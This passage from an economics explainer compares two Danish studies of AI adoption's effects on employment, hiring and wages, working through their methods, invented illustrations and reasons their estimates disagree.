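Humlum and Vestergaard liken the Danish pattern to the productivity J-curve. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained in 2021 that this curve comes partly from how statistics count investment. Suppose a firm of 100 people has 10 of them spend a year training colleagues and redesigning routines around a new tool. The firm sells 10% less with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls, even though the training and new routines are valuable. The next year everyone returns to their usual work and produces 15% more than before. On a graph,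 measured productivity dips and then rises above its starting point, like a J.

The computer is the usual precedent for a delayed effect. The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, compared the delay to the history of electricity. Factories at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else as it was. The large gains came decades later, when they gave machines their own motors and could arrange them to suit the work.

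Humlum and Vestergaard cannot test the J-curve directly because their data on firms' finances end in 2022, leaving them no measure of productivity after ChatGPT. Their survey offers only indirect support. About a quarter of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved fitting chatbots into the organisation's work, which is the kind of investment the theory describes. But only 8.4% of workers reported any new tasks, so at most about 2% were doing this kind of work. That seems too little to offset a large productivity gain, though IT departments and consultants outside the survey may have done more.

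Cowen's reading has a similar weakness, because a flat line to the end of 2024 could mark the start of a slow change or come just before a fast one. The null result holds for the first two years of chatbots and should not be used to forecast the effect of agents.

### More code, but less of a rise in software

In software, gains on a worker's tasks can shrink before they reach the firm's output, even with much better tools. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, linked the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, to records of the AI tools they used. They matched developers who adopted a tool with similar developers and compared what happened afterwards.

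The first generation of tools, which suggest the next few lines as a programmer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes to the code) by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive agents, which make changes while the programmer directs them, and 180% with agents that work on their own.

The 180% increase in commits led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases (versions of the software that people can install), according to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer teaches. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps on four large marketplaces rose moderately, but total app use did not rise.

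Their explanation is that production is only as fast as its slowest steps. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code, find out why it fails and persuade customers to use it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value so far below 1 means that each is of limited use without more of the other.

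This limit can be strong. An invented example combines AI and human effort using economists' standard formula for two inputs, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If AI's contribution rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even if AI's contribution became unlimited, output would rise by only 26%.

This helps to reconcile Gietelink Oldenziel's impression with the registers, since a programmer can see an enormous difference in the code while the employer sees a much smaller one in what it can sell. It also suggests that effects on pay and employment will lag behind improvements in the tools, but not that they will stay at zero. A 30% rise in releases is ten times the 3% of working time that Danish users reported saving in 2024. If people don't use more software when developers release more of it, firms have less reason to keep everyone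 they employ.

The study covers only software developers, who chose when to adopt each tool. Developers with a big project ahead may be more likely to try an agent, which would exaggerate the rise in commits. The fall from 180% to 30% is harder to explain that way, because both figures describe the same developers.

### Effects that users and non-users share

Comparing users with non-users can't detect the missing intercept, the part of an effect that both groups share. Suppose that 43% of workplaces encourage chatbots, as in the Danish survey, and that all workplaces are the same size. The table gives four invented cases of how employment might differ from its level without AI.

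| | Encouraging workplaces | Other workplaces | Estimated effect | True change overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All employers cut back | −5% | −5% | 0 | −5% |
| Only encouraging workplaces cut back | −5% | 0 | −5% | −2% |
| Other workplaces hire the people affected | −5% | +4% | −9% | 0 |

The estimate is the same in the first two rows, even though the whole occupation has shrunk by 5% in the second. This could happen if employers everywhere stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not they had adopted it. In the last row, workers have only been reshuffled, but the estimate looks like a large loss. Xinhua reported an explanation of this kind from Signe Krogstrup for the central bank's results.

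In Humlum and Vestergaard's study, the pay of non-users followed similar trends at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and at other workplaces. This suggests that chatbots did not affect the pay of non-users who worked alongside users, but the comparison can't detect effects that reach all workplaces.

They also build a model of the whole market. In the model, chatbots can affect non-users only through what users and their employers do. If users produce more, prices fall, and firms whose staff don't use chatbots earn less from the same work. If encouraging firms need fewer people, the others absorb them and wages fall. Here is the result in slightly simplified notation:

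w = −(1/ε) × (A·b − E·n) − ((ε − η)/(ε·η)) × Y

The unknown is w, the percentage change in pay rates at workplaces that don't encourage chatbots. On the right, b is how much more users' pay grew than non-users' at those workplaces, A is the share of their workers who use chatbots, n is the difference in employment growth between encouraging and other workplaces, E is the share of workplaces that encourage chatbots, and Y is the productivity gain across the whole occupation. The elasticity ε measures how readily customers move to a rival firm with lower prices, and η measures how much more they buy from the whole industry when its prices fall. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that b and n are about zero, and in the model their pay comparisons imply that Y is also about zero. Every term on the right is then about zero, so w is too.

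The model's weak point is how it measures productivity. It assumes a competitive labour market, where a user who becomes 3% more productive without the employer's help earns 3% more, so it treats the absence of a pay gap as the absence of a productivity gain. With pass-through of 5–15%, a 3% rise in productivity would barely change pay. Using that 3% in the formula gives a fall of about 0.8% in pay rates, which would be a small hidden loss. This calculation assumes elasticities of 4 and 2, and uses the shares of workers who use chatbots, 47% at workplaces that don't encourage them and 83% at those that do. The reply is reasonably convincing for effects that spread through prices and competition.

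Comparing adopters with non-adopters cannot rule out an effect from hiring freezes, because the model does not account for employers that react to AI without using it. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would bias their estimates towards zero. For example, in 2025 the head of the e-commerce company Shopify told teams to show why AI could not do the work before they asked for more staff. The comparison can detect the effect of such a rule if only enthusiastic adopters have it, but not if their rivals copy it.

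The remaining check covers the 11 occupations as a whole. From 2021 to 2024, they kept a steady share of about 20% of all hours worked in Denmark, and a similarly steady share of earnings. A collapse in office work would have lowered these shares. If employers had cut hours in these occupations by 5%, for example, their share of hours would have dropped to about 19.2%.

Smaller or narrower effects would be harder to see. Suppose employers normally hire 2% of their staff each month, and all of them cut hiring by 5% while departures stay the same. After two years, they would have 2.4% fewer staff, and the 20% share would have slipped to 19.6%. A single occupation could also lose many jobs with little effect on the share. Customer support had about 6,700 of the 425,000 workers in October 2022, so losing a fifth of those jobs would lower the share only from 20% to 19.95%. Office clerks and teachers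 together make up more than half of the total. Workers aged 22 to 25 lost ground within these occupations during the same period, even though the share held steady.

Non-users' reports that chatbots had not affected their earnings cannot rule out losses from a hiring freeze, because applicants who were not hired during the freeze were not surveyed.

Together, the replies make a large effect on all workers unlikely up to the end of 2024, but they do not rule out a freeze on junior hiring. Bonin and colleagues found that industries exposed to AI lost jobs, but that firms that had adopted AI account for only about a quarter of the loss. Hiring freezes at other firms might explain some of the rest, as might causes unrelated to AI.

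### Workers who had already lost their jobs

The 2024 survey covered only people employed in the 11 occupations that June, so a copywriter whose employer replaced her with a chatbot in 2023 could not take part if she was working in a shop or had no job by then.

A survey that covers only people who still have jobs can miss the effect of job losses. Suppose 100 marketing workers are at firms that encourage chatbots. In 2023, six lose their jobs and earn nothing, and the other 94 get a 2% raise. At other firms, everyone keeps their job and gets the same raise. A 2024 survey of people still employed would find no difference in pay growth between the two groups of firms, even though average earnings across all 100 workers at the encouraging firms fell by about 4%.

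The same restriction affects the one outcome that did change, the higher rate at which chatbot users had moved into new occupations. The survey reached only people who ended up in the 11 occupations, so the researchers could observe moves into those occupations but not out of them. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this and use the registers to look for people who left.

To capture job losses, the Danish studies use incumbents, staff who had joined a workplace well before ChatGPT and whom the registers follow even if they later left. The survey is needed only to establish whether the workplace encouraged chatbot use, which colleagues still there in 2024 could answer. In the invented example, the six people who lost their jobs would be counted, and the hours of the whole group would fall.

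In the real data, incumbents at workplaces that encouraged AI use fared no differently from incumbents elsewhere. Changes in incumbents' hours varied about seven times less than changes in total employment, so even much smaller differences would have shown up. This largely answers the objection for incumbents.

The researchers sampled only workplaces that still had someone in the occupation in mid-2024. If a company had closed its whole customer support department the year before and left the questions to a chatbot, its support staff would be in neither comparison group. AI would have replaced the most people in cases like this, and the study does not show how common they were.

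The other gap concerns young workers. To count as an incumbent, a worker must have been in the same workplace for almost two years before ChatGPT came out, which excludes most people in their first job. The comparison of early-career shares includes them, but it would miss graduates whom every employer turned down in 2023 for the same reason.

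## Following early-adopting firms: the Danmarks Nationalbank results

Bonin and colleagues started with firms that adopted AI early rather than with individual workers. Their monthly data run to late 2025, almost a year later than Humlum and Vestergaard's.

### Comparing each firm with its own past

The researchers linked Statistics Denmark's yearly firm survey to the monthly register. According to slides Bonin and colleagues presented at a Bank of England conference in June 2026, the linked sample covers 4,468 firms with about 750,000 employees, just under a third of all employees at Danish firms with at least ten staff. The researchers compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms that never reported using it. Firms that adopted AI before or after 2023 are in neither group.

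From the start, adopters were larger than non-adopters, had more educated staff and more often belonged to industries where AI could do much of the work, which broadly matches what Pulito and colleagues found in their survey. Comparing the two groups' headcounts would mostly have measured those differences, so the central bank's economists measured how far each firm departed from its earlier trend.

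The Danmarks Nationalbank study starts with each firm's monthly employment in full-time equivalents and removes the usual seasonal pattern, so that a garden centre that takes on staff every April doesn't seem to expand each spring. It then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the firm's employment in 2021 and 2022, which assumes growth at a constant percentage rate, and extends the line forward to estimate expected employment. Finally, it compares adopters' departures from their lines with those of non-adopters in the same industry and month. If higher interest rates hurt builders in 2024, for example, builders in both groups would have suffered, and the comparison would cancel that out.

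Here is an invented example with two firms in one industry.

| | FTEs, January 2023 | Yearly growth, 2021–22 | Expected FTEs, January 2025 | Actual FTEs, January 2025 | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopter | 50 | 4% | 54.1 | 51.4 | −5% |
| Non-adopter | 30 | 2% | 31.2 | 31.5 | +1% |

The estimated gap is 6%, even though the adopter's staff grew by about 3% over the two years. The non-adopter's staff grew by 5%, so only 2 points of the gap come from what the firms did after January 2023. The other 4 points come from the faster growth expected of the adopter, and they are only as reliable as the assumption that its earlier pace would have continued.

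The June slides write the comparison as a regression, here slightly simplified:

Ỹ_ft = δ_industry + δ_size + μ_t + β_t · AI_f + ε_ft

Ỹ_ft is firm *f*'s departure from its path in month *t*. The two δ terms and μ_t remove effects common to firms in the same industry, size group or month. AI_f marks adopters, and β_t is again the monthly gap between adopters and other firms, here relative to January 2023. The researchers weight the sample to represent Danish firms, so the result is an average across firms, not workers.

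### An 11% shortfall, all of it at smaller firms

Before 2023, both groups kept almost exactly to their paths. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a line fitted to 2021 and 2022 necessarily runs through the middle of the data for those years. From 2023 onwards, adopters fell steadily behind.

| Employment at 2023 adopters | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| All adopters, two years after adoption | about 6% |
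| All adopters, late 2025 | about 11% |
| Adopters with fewer than 100 FTEs, late 2025 | about 15% |
| Larger adopters | none detectable |
| Occupations exposed to AI | about 25% |
| Other occupations | about 7% |
| Staff with under two years at the firm | about 24% |

Bonin and colleagues give some of these results in log points. One log point is a difference of 0.01 between two natural logarithms. Small changes are nearly the same in log points as in percentages, but larger ones differ. The shortfall at smaller adopters is 16 log points, which is 1 − e^(−0.16), or about 15%, and the shortfall in recent recruits is 28 log points, or about 24%. Economists like log points because equal rises and falls cancel exactly, whereas a firm that loses 15% and then gains 15% is still about 2% short of where it started.

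The smaller adopters account for the whole employment gap. Total employment at the larger ones stayed on its earlier trend, but they shifted jobs from exposed occupations to others. A manufacturer with 600 employees, for example, can let its invoicing team shrink and hire more technicians, while a firm of 20 with one bookkeeper can only replace that person or leave the post empty.

The survey may also hide some effects of AI at large firms. It takes one answer for the whole firm, so a manufacturer counts as an adopter even if only its marketing department uses AI. Any effect on that department would barely change the firm's total employment. The flat result for large firms is therefore weaker evidence that AI did not affect their staffing than it first appears.

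### Fewer recruits, not more departures

The shortfall arose because adopters hired fewer people than expected, while departures did not rise. A hypothetical firm of 100 people that normally replaces two leavers a month would make 68 hires between January 2023 and November 2025. If it made 57 instead, it would end up 11 people short without dismissing anyone.

Data on staff tenure support this. Employment of people who had joined within the past two years fell about 24% below trend, and the adopters' workforce grew older. These figures fit the overall shortfall fairly well. If these recruits normally make up 45% of a firm's staff, having 24% fewer of them makes the firm about 11% smaller.

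The fall was also sharper among young, university-educated workers, and the June slides show it mainly among people under 30. But new recruits tend to be younger than existing staff, so any cut in hiring will affect young people most. The age pattern alone therefore doesn't show that AI had taken over junior work.

The pattern by occupation is more informative, because there is no obvious reason for a general cut in hiring to be concentrated in the jobs most exposed to AI. The June slides describe the affected jobs both as ones where AI can substitute for people and as ones where it augments (helps) them, which leaves some doubt about what kind of exposure matters. If AI mostly helps, the likely explanation is that fewer recruits each produce more, rather than that software does the job alone.

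A few collapsing firms could also produce a large average shortfall. To check, the researchers ranked the smaller firms by their growth relative to trend, separately for adopters and non-adopters, and compared the two rankings. The fastest growers did about equally well in both groups. Around and below the middle, adopters grew significantly less than non-adopters. Adopters also seemed to do worse at the very bottom, but those estimates were too imprecise to interpret.

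So the average reflects weaker growth at many ordinary firms. Firms with more orders than they can fill may keep hiring whether or not they use AI, while firms with steady orders may leave a post empty if AI covers part of the work. But the same ranking could appear if weak sales led firms to adopt AI to save money.

These breakdowns rest on fewer firms than the total sample of 4,468. AI use rose by 13 percentage points between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, so the first-time adopters probably number in the hundreds. Dividing them by size, growth and occupation leaves small groups, so the overall pattern deserves more confidence than any single figure.

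### Why flat wages are hard to interpret

Hourly wages at adopters moved in line with those at non-adopters. Bonin and colleagues warn in their slides that this null result is partly due to the design, because comparing firms within an industry cannot detect occupation-wide wage changes.

Suppose half the advertising agencies in Copenhagen adopt AI and need fewer graphic designers. Designers who can't find work at those agencies apply to the others, which no longer have to offer as much to fill a post. Pay for designers then grows more slowly at every agency, whether or not it uses AI. Comparing agencies that adopted AI with those that didn't would show no effect on wages, although every designer in the city had lost out. This is the missing intercept problem within a single occupation. The effect disappears more completely when workers can change employers easily, as they can in Denmark.

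A change in who works at the firm can also distort the average. The slides track the firm's average hourly wage, typically about 240 kroner in the sample. A firm with 20 junior staff on 180 kroner and 80 senior staff on 255 would average 240. If 11 juniors left and the firm did not replace them, the average would rise about 3%, to 247, without anyone getting a raise. A flat average at a firm that has cut junior hiring could therefore hide slower pay growth for the people still there. The missing recruits were often graduates, who earn more than others their age, so the distortion is probably smaller than in this example.

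The employment results don't have the second weakness, because they count full-time equivalents. The wage result is best read as evidence that adopters paid the same kind of worker about as much as their competitors did.

### How much the estimate depends on the method

The size of the gap varied with the method. In June, Bonin and colleagues estimated a shortfall of about 8% over two years, compared with 6% in September's working paper.

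A change in the industry controls may explain part of the difference. The June regression controls for industry and month separately, so it doesn't remove the effect of a slump that hits a single industry in a particular year. In September, the researchers compared firms within the same industry and month, which does remove it. If adopters clustered in industries that did badly after 2023, the stricter comparison would give a smaller gap.

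Another version in the slides gave a larger gap, about 14%. It used entropy balancing, which gives some non-adopters more weight and others less until their average size, wage bill, hours and hourly wage before 2023 match the adopters'. The larger gap suggests that differences in size and pay were not creating the result. But the method can only balance what the registers record, which doesn't include a manager's ambitions or a large order that a firm was about to lose.

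The researchers also repeated the June analysis with firms weighted by number of employees, and describe the pattern as qualitatively the same. This fits poorly with their later finding that larger adopters stayed on trend, because those firms carry most of the weight in the repeated analysis. Either the decline in that analysis came from firms with a minority of the weight, or the September method changed the result for large firms.

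Bonin and colleagues got a range of about −8% to +5% from annual accounts, which was too wide to show the gap. This is partly because two years of accounts give only two observations for estimating a firm's earlier growth, while two years of monthly records give 24. A line fits any two points exactly, so one unusual year can distort the whole projection. The accounts also end in 2024, when the monthly data put the gap at around 6%, inside that range. The 11% figure is for a later date, so the accounts can't contradict it.

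All the monthly versions point to lower employment at adopting firms, with estimated reductions of 6% to 14% over roughly two years. That range reflects the uncertainty about the size of the difference better than any single estimate.

### Why national employment has not moved

The gap comes from firms that adopted AI in 2023 and had fewer than 100 FTEs, which employ too few people to noticeably change the national figures. If, for illustration, they employed 3% of all Danish employees, a 15% shortfall would equal 0.45% of national employment, spread over almost three years. Ordinary ups and downs in the economy would easily hide it.

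Other employers may also have hired the people whom adopters did not, which is Krogstrup's explanation. If so, part of the 11% gap is extra growth at non-adopters. According to the June slides, AI is spreading slowly enough, relative to normal staff turnover, for workers to find jobs elsewhere. Employment rose at firms that never adopted AI, and industries that use little AI grew relative to the rest. Since early 2023, neither employment rates nor hourly wages had clearly diverged between younger and older people.

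Employment did fall in industries exposed to AI. In June, the researchers measured an industry's exposure by the share of its January 2023 jobs that were at firms adopting AI that year. They checked, month by month, whether employment fell further below its earlier path in industries with a higher share. The September working paper attributes only about a quarter of this industry-level decline to adopters shrinking more than other firms in their industry. The rest arises because exposed industries contain more firms that were shrinking anyway, whether or not they adopted AI.

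A hypothetical example shows how the split works. In one industry, adopters hold 40% of the jobs and end up 5.5% below trend, while the other firms end up 3% below, so the industry as a whole is 4% below. A second industry has no adopters and stays on trend. The adoption channel accounts for 1 point of the 4-point difference between the industries, which is the adopters' extra 2.5-point shortfall multiplied by their 40% share of jobs. The other 3 points are the shortfall shared by all firms in the first industry.

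Those 3 points could have nothing to do with AI, since industries such as software and consulting may have slowed for other reasons. But AI could also shrink firms that never adopt it. If a translation agency's customers start using chatbots to translate their own documents, translation agencies lose work even if they don't use AI themselves. The decomposition counts that loss as composition. The one-quarter share therefore doesn't set an upper limit on AI's role in these industries, and it doesn't prove that AI caused the rest.

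The June slides attribute the industry results mainly to "always-adopters", firms that already used AI before 2023. These firms have had the longest time to adjust, but they are outside the main comparison. Their decline may instead come from other traits of firms that adopt new technology early.

### What the economists decline to claim

Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall, because the same strategy probably determines both a firm's use of AI and its staffing. For example, a new chief executive who wants a leaner company might buy AI licences and freeze recruitment. The company would have hired fewer people even without the licences. Comparing it with its industry or its own past doesn't solve the problem, because the change of direction is new.

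A general drive to save money would probably have affected most kinds of job, but the shortfall in exposed occupations was more than three times as large as in others. Large adopters also shifted staff between the two groups without shrinking overall. That shift is hard to explain without AI, or at least without managers believing that AI would soon do some of the work.

However, employment in the less exposed occupations also fell 7% short. For shortfalls of 25% and 7% to average 11%, exposed occupations would have to make up about 22% of jobs, and the less exposed ones would account for half of the missing employment. If something unrelated to AI held back hiring by 7% across the whole firm, and AI caused only the additional 18 points in exposed occupations, AI would explain about 4 of the 11 points (0.22 × 18). This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, but it indicates how far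 the causal effect could be below the headline figure.

About half of the adopters also reported that AI had not yet been profitable. If it had let them manage with a tenth fewer staff, more of them would probably have reported that it was profitable, unless the cost of introducing it had so far offset the savings.

Sales figures would show whether adopters produced as much as before with fewer people or had less work, but the monthly register doesn't contain them and the accounts stop in 2024. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Artificial intelligence can boost productivity in the Danish economy* describes the size and timing of any productivity gain as considerably uncertain, and the employment study doesn't resolve this.

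### How the bank and the press presented the findings

On 16 September 2026, the same day as the working paper, the central bank published a companion analysis whose title translates as "Artificial intelligence and the labour market: the transition has begun". Danmarks Nationalbank credits it to Saman Darougheh, Asbjørn Klein, Andreas Kuchler and Morten Spange. Darougheh and Kuchler also wrote the working paper with a third economist, and both publications link Statistics Denmark's data on AI use to records of employment and pay, so the analysis is not an independent confirmation.

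Xinhua reported that Signe Krogstrup, the governor who presented it, told the press, "The transformation we expected from AI has begun in Denmark." Myllerup (2026) reported in the business newspaper Børsen that she called the development a concrete sign that companies were adapting, but would not call it a sign that AI had begun to take jobs in Denmark. In B.T.'s *Analyse* (2026), she added that a flexible labour market and widespread digitalisation put Denmark in a good position to benefit from AI.

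Some headlines went further than the economists had. B.T.'s headline translates as "AI makes Danish companies hire fewer people". Politiken's *Nu ser Nationalbanken konsekvenserne af kunstig intelligens* (2026) topped the paper's most-read list under a headline with the words "på grund af ai" ("because of AI"). Bonin and colleagues describe a difference between firms that chose AI and firms that did not, but both headlines present it as cause and effect.

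In a Bloomberg interview that November, which the Israeli news site ynet covered in *מפטרת בלי בעיה* (2026), Krogstrup said the bank did not expect AI to have a material effect on the overall figures until at least the end of 2028, though "pockets of unemployment" might appear in some groups. She credited Denmark's "flexicurity" model with helping firms adapt their workforce quickly and helping people in shrinking occupations find new work. The model combines easy hiring and firing with income support and retraining for people who lose their jobs. She expected countries with more rigid labour markets to find the change harder.

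Finding work at firms without AI was probably easier in 2023, when about 15% of firms used it, than it is now that 59% do. Later adopters may not follow the same path as the 2023 group, and many will be large firms, whose total employment has so far held up. But if employment at smaller firms that adopted later also falls 15% short, fewer firms will be left to make up the difference. Krogstrup was concerned about people entering the labour market, and wanted companies, and perhaps governments, to consider how young people will find a first job and learn from it.

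## Why the two Danish studies disagree

Humlum and Vestergaard's records stop in December 2024, a year before Bonin and colleagues' do, but the extra year explains only part of the disagreement. Bonin and colleagues put the employment shortfall at AI-adopting firms at about 6% after two years, around the end of 2024. At that point Humlum and Vestergaard found roughly no effect, and could exclude a difference of more than 2% in hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. With the extra year of data, Bonin and colleagues' estimate grew to 11%.

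The disagreement is probably larger than those two figures suggest. The 6% covers all of a firm's staff, while the 2% limit covers only staff in the 11 occupations, which are highly exposed to AI. By late 2025 the shortfall was 25% in exposed occupations and 11% overall. If the ratio was the same a year earlier, when the overall shortfall was 6%, the shortfall in exposed occupations was about 14%. This is a rough estimate, because the two studies define exposed occupations differently.

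### The designs side by side

| | Humlum and Vestergaard, workplace results | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A workplace's staff in one of 11 occupations | A whole firm |
| Adopter | Workplace that encourages chatbot use | Firm that first reported using any AI in 2023 |
| Who reports it | Employees, in late 2024 | Usually a senior IT employee, every year |
| Adoption date | Unknown; changes measured from November 2022 | During 2023; changes measured from January 2023 |
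| Sectors | Public and private | Private, outside finance |
| Size | Any | At least ten employees |
| Weighting | Ordinary least squares on randomly drawn workplaces | Weights that make the sample represent Danish firms |
| Comparison group | Workplaces that do not encourage chatbots, same occupation and month | Firms reporting no AI use, same industry and month |
| Last data | December 2024 | Late 2025 |

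### Late starters, public employers and large firms

The central bank's adopters all started in 2023, while the workplaces that encouraged AI use in Humlum and Vestergaard's study could have started at any time before the survey in late 2024. If they followed the same timetable as firms in Statistics Denmark's survey, where AI use rose from 15% to 28% to 42% between 2023 and 2025, about a third of them started in 2024. If, by the end of that year, those late starters had 2% fewer staff than they otherwise would have had and the others had 6% fewer, the average would be 4.7%, which Humlum and Vestergaard should still have detected. They report separate results for workers who were using ChatGPT by 2023, but not for workplaces that started early.

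Public employers could dilute the effect further. Teachers and office clerks in the public sector make up about a third of the people who answered the worker survey, while the central bank's study includes no public employers. If public employers cut no jobs and made up a third of the comparison, the 4.7% effect would shrink to 3.1%. The dilution is probably smaller, because few schools encourage chatbots and the estimate depends mostly on occupations where employers are more evenly split between those that encourage them and those that don't.

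Firm size matters because the central bank found the shortfall only at adopters with fewer than 100 FTEs. The shortfall was 15% at those firms, zero at larger ones and 11% on average, so the smaller firms must have almost three-quarters of the weight in the average. They probably have less in Humlum and Vestergaard's study. It samples workplaces, and a branch office with 12 staff may belong to a company with 3,000. The survey was also more likely to include large offices. About 22% of the people invited gave a usable answer, so an office with one invited accountant had a 22% chance of appearing in the data, and an office with ten had about a 92% chance if each decided independently whether to respond.

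If small firms had half the weight among private employers instead of three-quarters, the 3.1% would fall to about 2.1%. Timing, sector and firm size could therefore together reduce a 6% shortfall to about the smallest that Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out. The shares in this calculation are guesses, so it shows only that these three factors could explain the disagreement for employment as a whole.

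Firm size explains less of the disagreement over exposed occupations, because large adopters also moved jobs out of them. Adjusting the 14% only for late starters and public employers still leaves about 7%, far outside the limit. In the June version of the central bank study, Bonin and colleagues still found a decline when they weighted firms by employment, which also counts against firm size as the explanation.

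### Any AI, or chatbots

A firm that uses older AI software to sort invoices counts as an adopter in the central bank's study but not in Humlum and Vestergaard's, which covers only chatbots. If older kinds of AI replace more labour than chatbots do, the central bank would find a larger effect. However, Bonin and colleagues attribute the rise in AI use between 2023 and 2025 almost entirely to tools that generate text and code, so most of their adopters probably took up much the same technology as Humlum and Vestergaard's.

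The size of the shortfall is harder to explain by chatbot use. Danish users reported saving about 3% of their hours. Even if everyone at an adopting firm saved that much, and the firm used all the saved time to leave posts unfilled, employment would be 3% lower, half the shortfall the central bank found by the end of 2024. To produce the same output with 6% fewer people, output per worker would have to rise by more than 3% a year. Abildgren and Jensen, in *Kunstig intelligens kan løfte produktiviteten i dansk økonomi*, estimate that AI could add 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points a year to productivity growth across the Danish economy. Early adopters may well gain more than the average firm, but some of the missing jobs probably have another cause, such as weaker orders or general cost-cutting.

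The definition of adoption based on firms' reports is more likely to pick up such causes than the one based on encouragement. Telling staff to try ChatGPT takes a manager little effort and need not be part of any plan for the size of the workforce. A firm that reports adopting AI has more often made a strategic decision, and the same strategy may include hiring fewer people. Observable traits of firms explain almost none of the variation in encouragement within an occupation, whereas Bonin and colleagues describe adoption as far from random. Humlum and Vestergaard found no loss of employment even in workplaces that combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training, which is the closest their study comes to capturing a strategic decision.

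The studies' different comparison groups do not explain why their results disagree. Humlum and Vestergaard compare workplaces within an occupation without matching them by industry, so a slump in one industry could affect their result. The central bank found that AI-exposed industries were losing jobs for reasons mostly unrelated to which firms adopted AI. If workplaces that encourage AI use are concentrated in those industries, they should do worse than the others, but Humlum and Vestergaard did not find this.

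### How each study handles trends

Both studies have to estimate how adopters would have grown without AI, and they do it in opposite ways.

In their yearly estimates, Humlum and Vestergaard fit one straight trend to the adopters as a group, using every month in the data, including those after ChatGPT's release. If adopters fall slightly further behind each month after November 2022, the trend line tilts downwards to fit those months too, and the estimated effect shrinks.

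This partly explains why their gap of about 4% in changes of occupation shrank to 1.3% in the pooled estimate. If a 6% shortfall in employment shrank in the same proportion, it would be about 2%.

Bonin and colleagues fit each firm's trend only to 2021 and 2022, so later events can't affect it, but extending the trend is risky if those years were unusual. Suppose a firm of 50 people normally grows 2% a year but grew 5% a year in 2021 and 2022, when many firms were rehiring after the pandemic. If its growth then returns to 2%, after three years it has 53.1 people, about 8% fewer than the 57.9 the extended trend predicts, even though AI had no effect.

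An error that affects adopters and non-adopters equally cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if a period of fast growth made firms more likely to adopt AI, perhaps because they had money to spend, and that growth then ended. To produce the whole 11%, adopters' trends would have to be too steep by about 4 points a year relative to those of non-adopters in the same industry.

The table applies each method to two invented cases, with monthly data from January 2021 to December 2024. In the first, adopters and non-adopters grow at the same pace until November 2022, and AI then lowers adopters' annual growth by 3 percentage points. In the second, AI has no effect, but adopters grow 3 percentage points a year faster than non-adopters until November 2022 and then slow to the same pace.

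| Estimated gap in employment, in points | AI slowly reduces employment | An earlier growth lead ends |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of AI, December 2024 | −6 | 0 |
| Central bank's method, December 2024 | −6 | −6 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard's monthly method, December 2024 | −6 | 0 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard's yearly method, 2024 | −3 | −3 |

In the first case, the yearly method halves the gap, partly because it averages over 2024 and partly because the trend it subtracts includes some of the effect. In the second case, it shows a loss where there is none. Only the monthly method, which subtracts no trend, distinguishes the two cases. In the second, it would show adopters pulling ahead before November 2022.

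Humlum and Vestergaard publish estimates with and without the trend adjustment. Their unadjusted monthly figures show no change in hours at workplaces that encourage chatbot use, so the adjustment cannot be hiding a 6% decline. They also report that workplaces with different chatbot policies had followed similar paths before ChatGPT. A decline could still be hidden if the encouraging workplaces would otherwise have started to grow faster in 2023, but the earlier data show no sign of that.

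The central bank's evidence on its own trends is more mixed. Adopters and non-adopters stayed close to their trend lines before 2023, which makes it unlikely that adopters' growth was already slowing in late 2022 but doesn't show that the pace would have lasted. The flat result for large adopters is more useful because it shows that the method doesn't automatically produce a shortfall for adopters. But small firms grow less steadily, so a temporary spurt distorts their trends more. In a firm of 20, one extra recruit over two years makes the trend about 2.5 percentage points a year steeper.

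Two other details are weak evidence against a trend error. If the trend lines had been too steep for all adopters, the fastest-growing adopters should also have fallen behind the fastest-growing non-adopters, and they did not. A constant error would also widen the gap at a constant rate, so a gap of 6% after two years would reach about 8.5% by late 2025, not the reported 11%. However, these figures are rounded, and Bonin and colleagues describe the widening as roughly linear.

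### Where the studies agree

Neither study found an effect on hourly wages, though neither design can detect a change in pay that affects a whole occupation. Neither study found that adopters were pushing people out of their jobs.

The central bank's finding of reduced hiring is also compatible with Humlum and Vestergaard's results, which rule out only monthly hiring differences above 0.5% of employment. A shortfall that reaches 6% in two years needs a difference of 0.25% a month. The studies therefore conflict on total hours, where small monthly differences add up, and on young workers, whose share of jobs did not fall at workplaces that encouraged AI use.

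The studies also agree that any effect on national employment was too small to see. This leaves room for other readings of the Danish figures, such as the employers' organisation Dansk Industri's conclusion that AI creates jobs, reported by Johannesson (2026), in *Tager AI dit job?*

### Analyses that would settle it

The most direct test is to run each method on the other study's sample. Researchers could fit a 2021–2022 trend to every workplace in Humlum and Vestergaard's survey and extend it. If workplaces that encouraged AI use fell 6% behind, the difference in method would explain the disagreement. Researchers could also compare the central bank's adopters with non-adopters month by month without removing any trends. If the gap vanished and adopters had been pulling ahead before 2023, the projected growth would be producing most of the result. If the gap remained, the disagreement would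 have to come from which employers each study covers.

Matching the samples would test that. Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison could be limited to private workplaces outside finance in firms with 10 to 100 FTEs, and the central bank's comparison could be limited to staff in the 11 occupations. Some employers probably appear in both surveys, so researchers could check whether staff feel encouraged to use AI at the firms that report using it. But Statistics Denmark surveys every firm with 100 or more employees and only a sample of smaller ones, so the overlap would be lowest among the small firms that account for the shortfall.

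The central bank's monthly data go back to 2018, so researchers could also run a test as if the 2023 adopters had started in 2020. They would fit each firm's trend to 2018 and 2019 and check whether these firms fell behind by 2022, a gap that chatbots could not have caused. The pandemic complicates this test, but comparing firms within the same industry would remove much of its effect.

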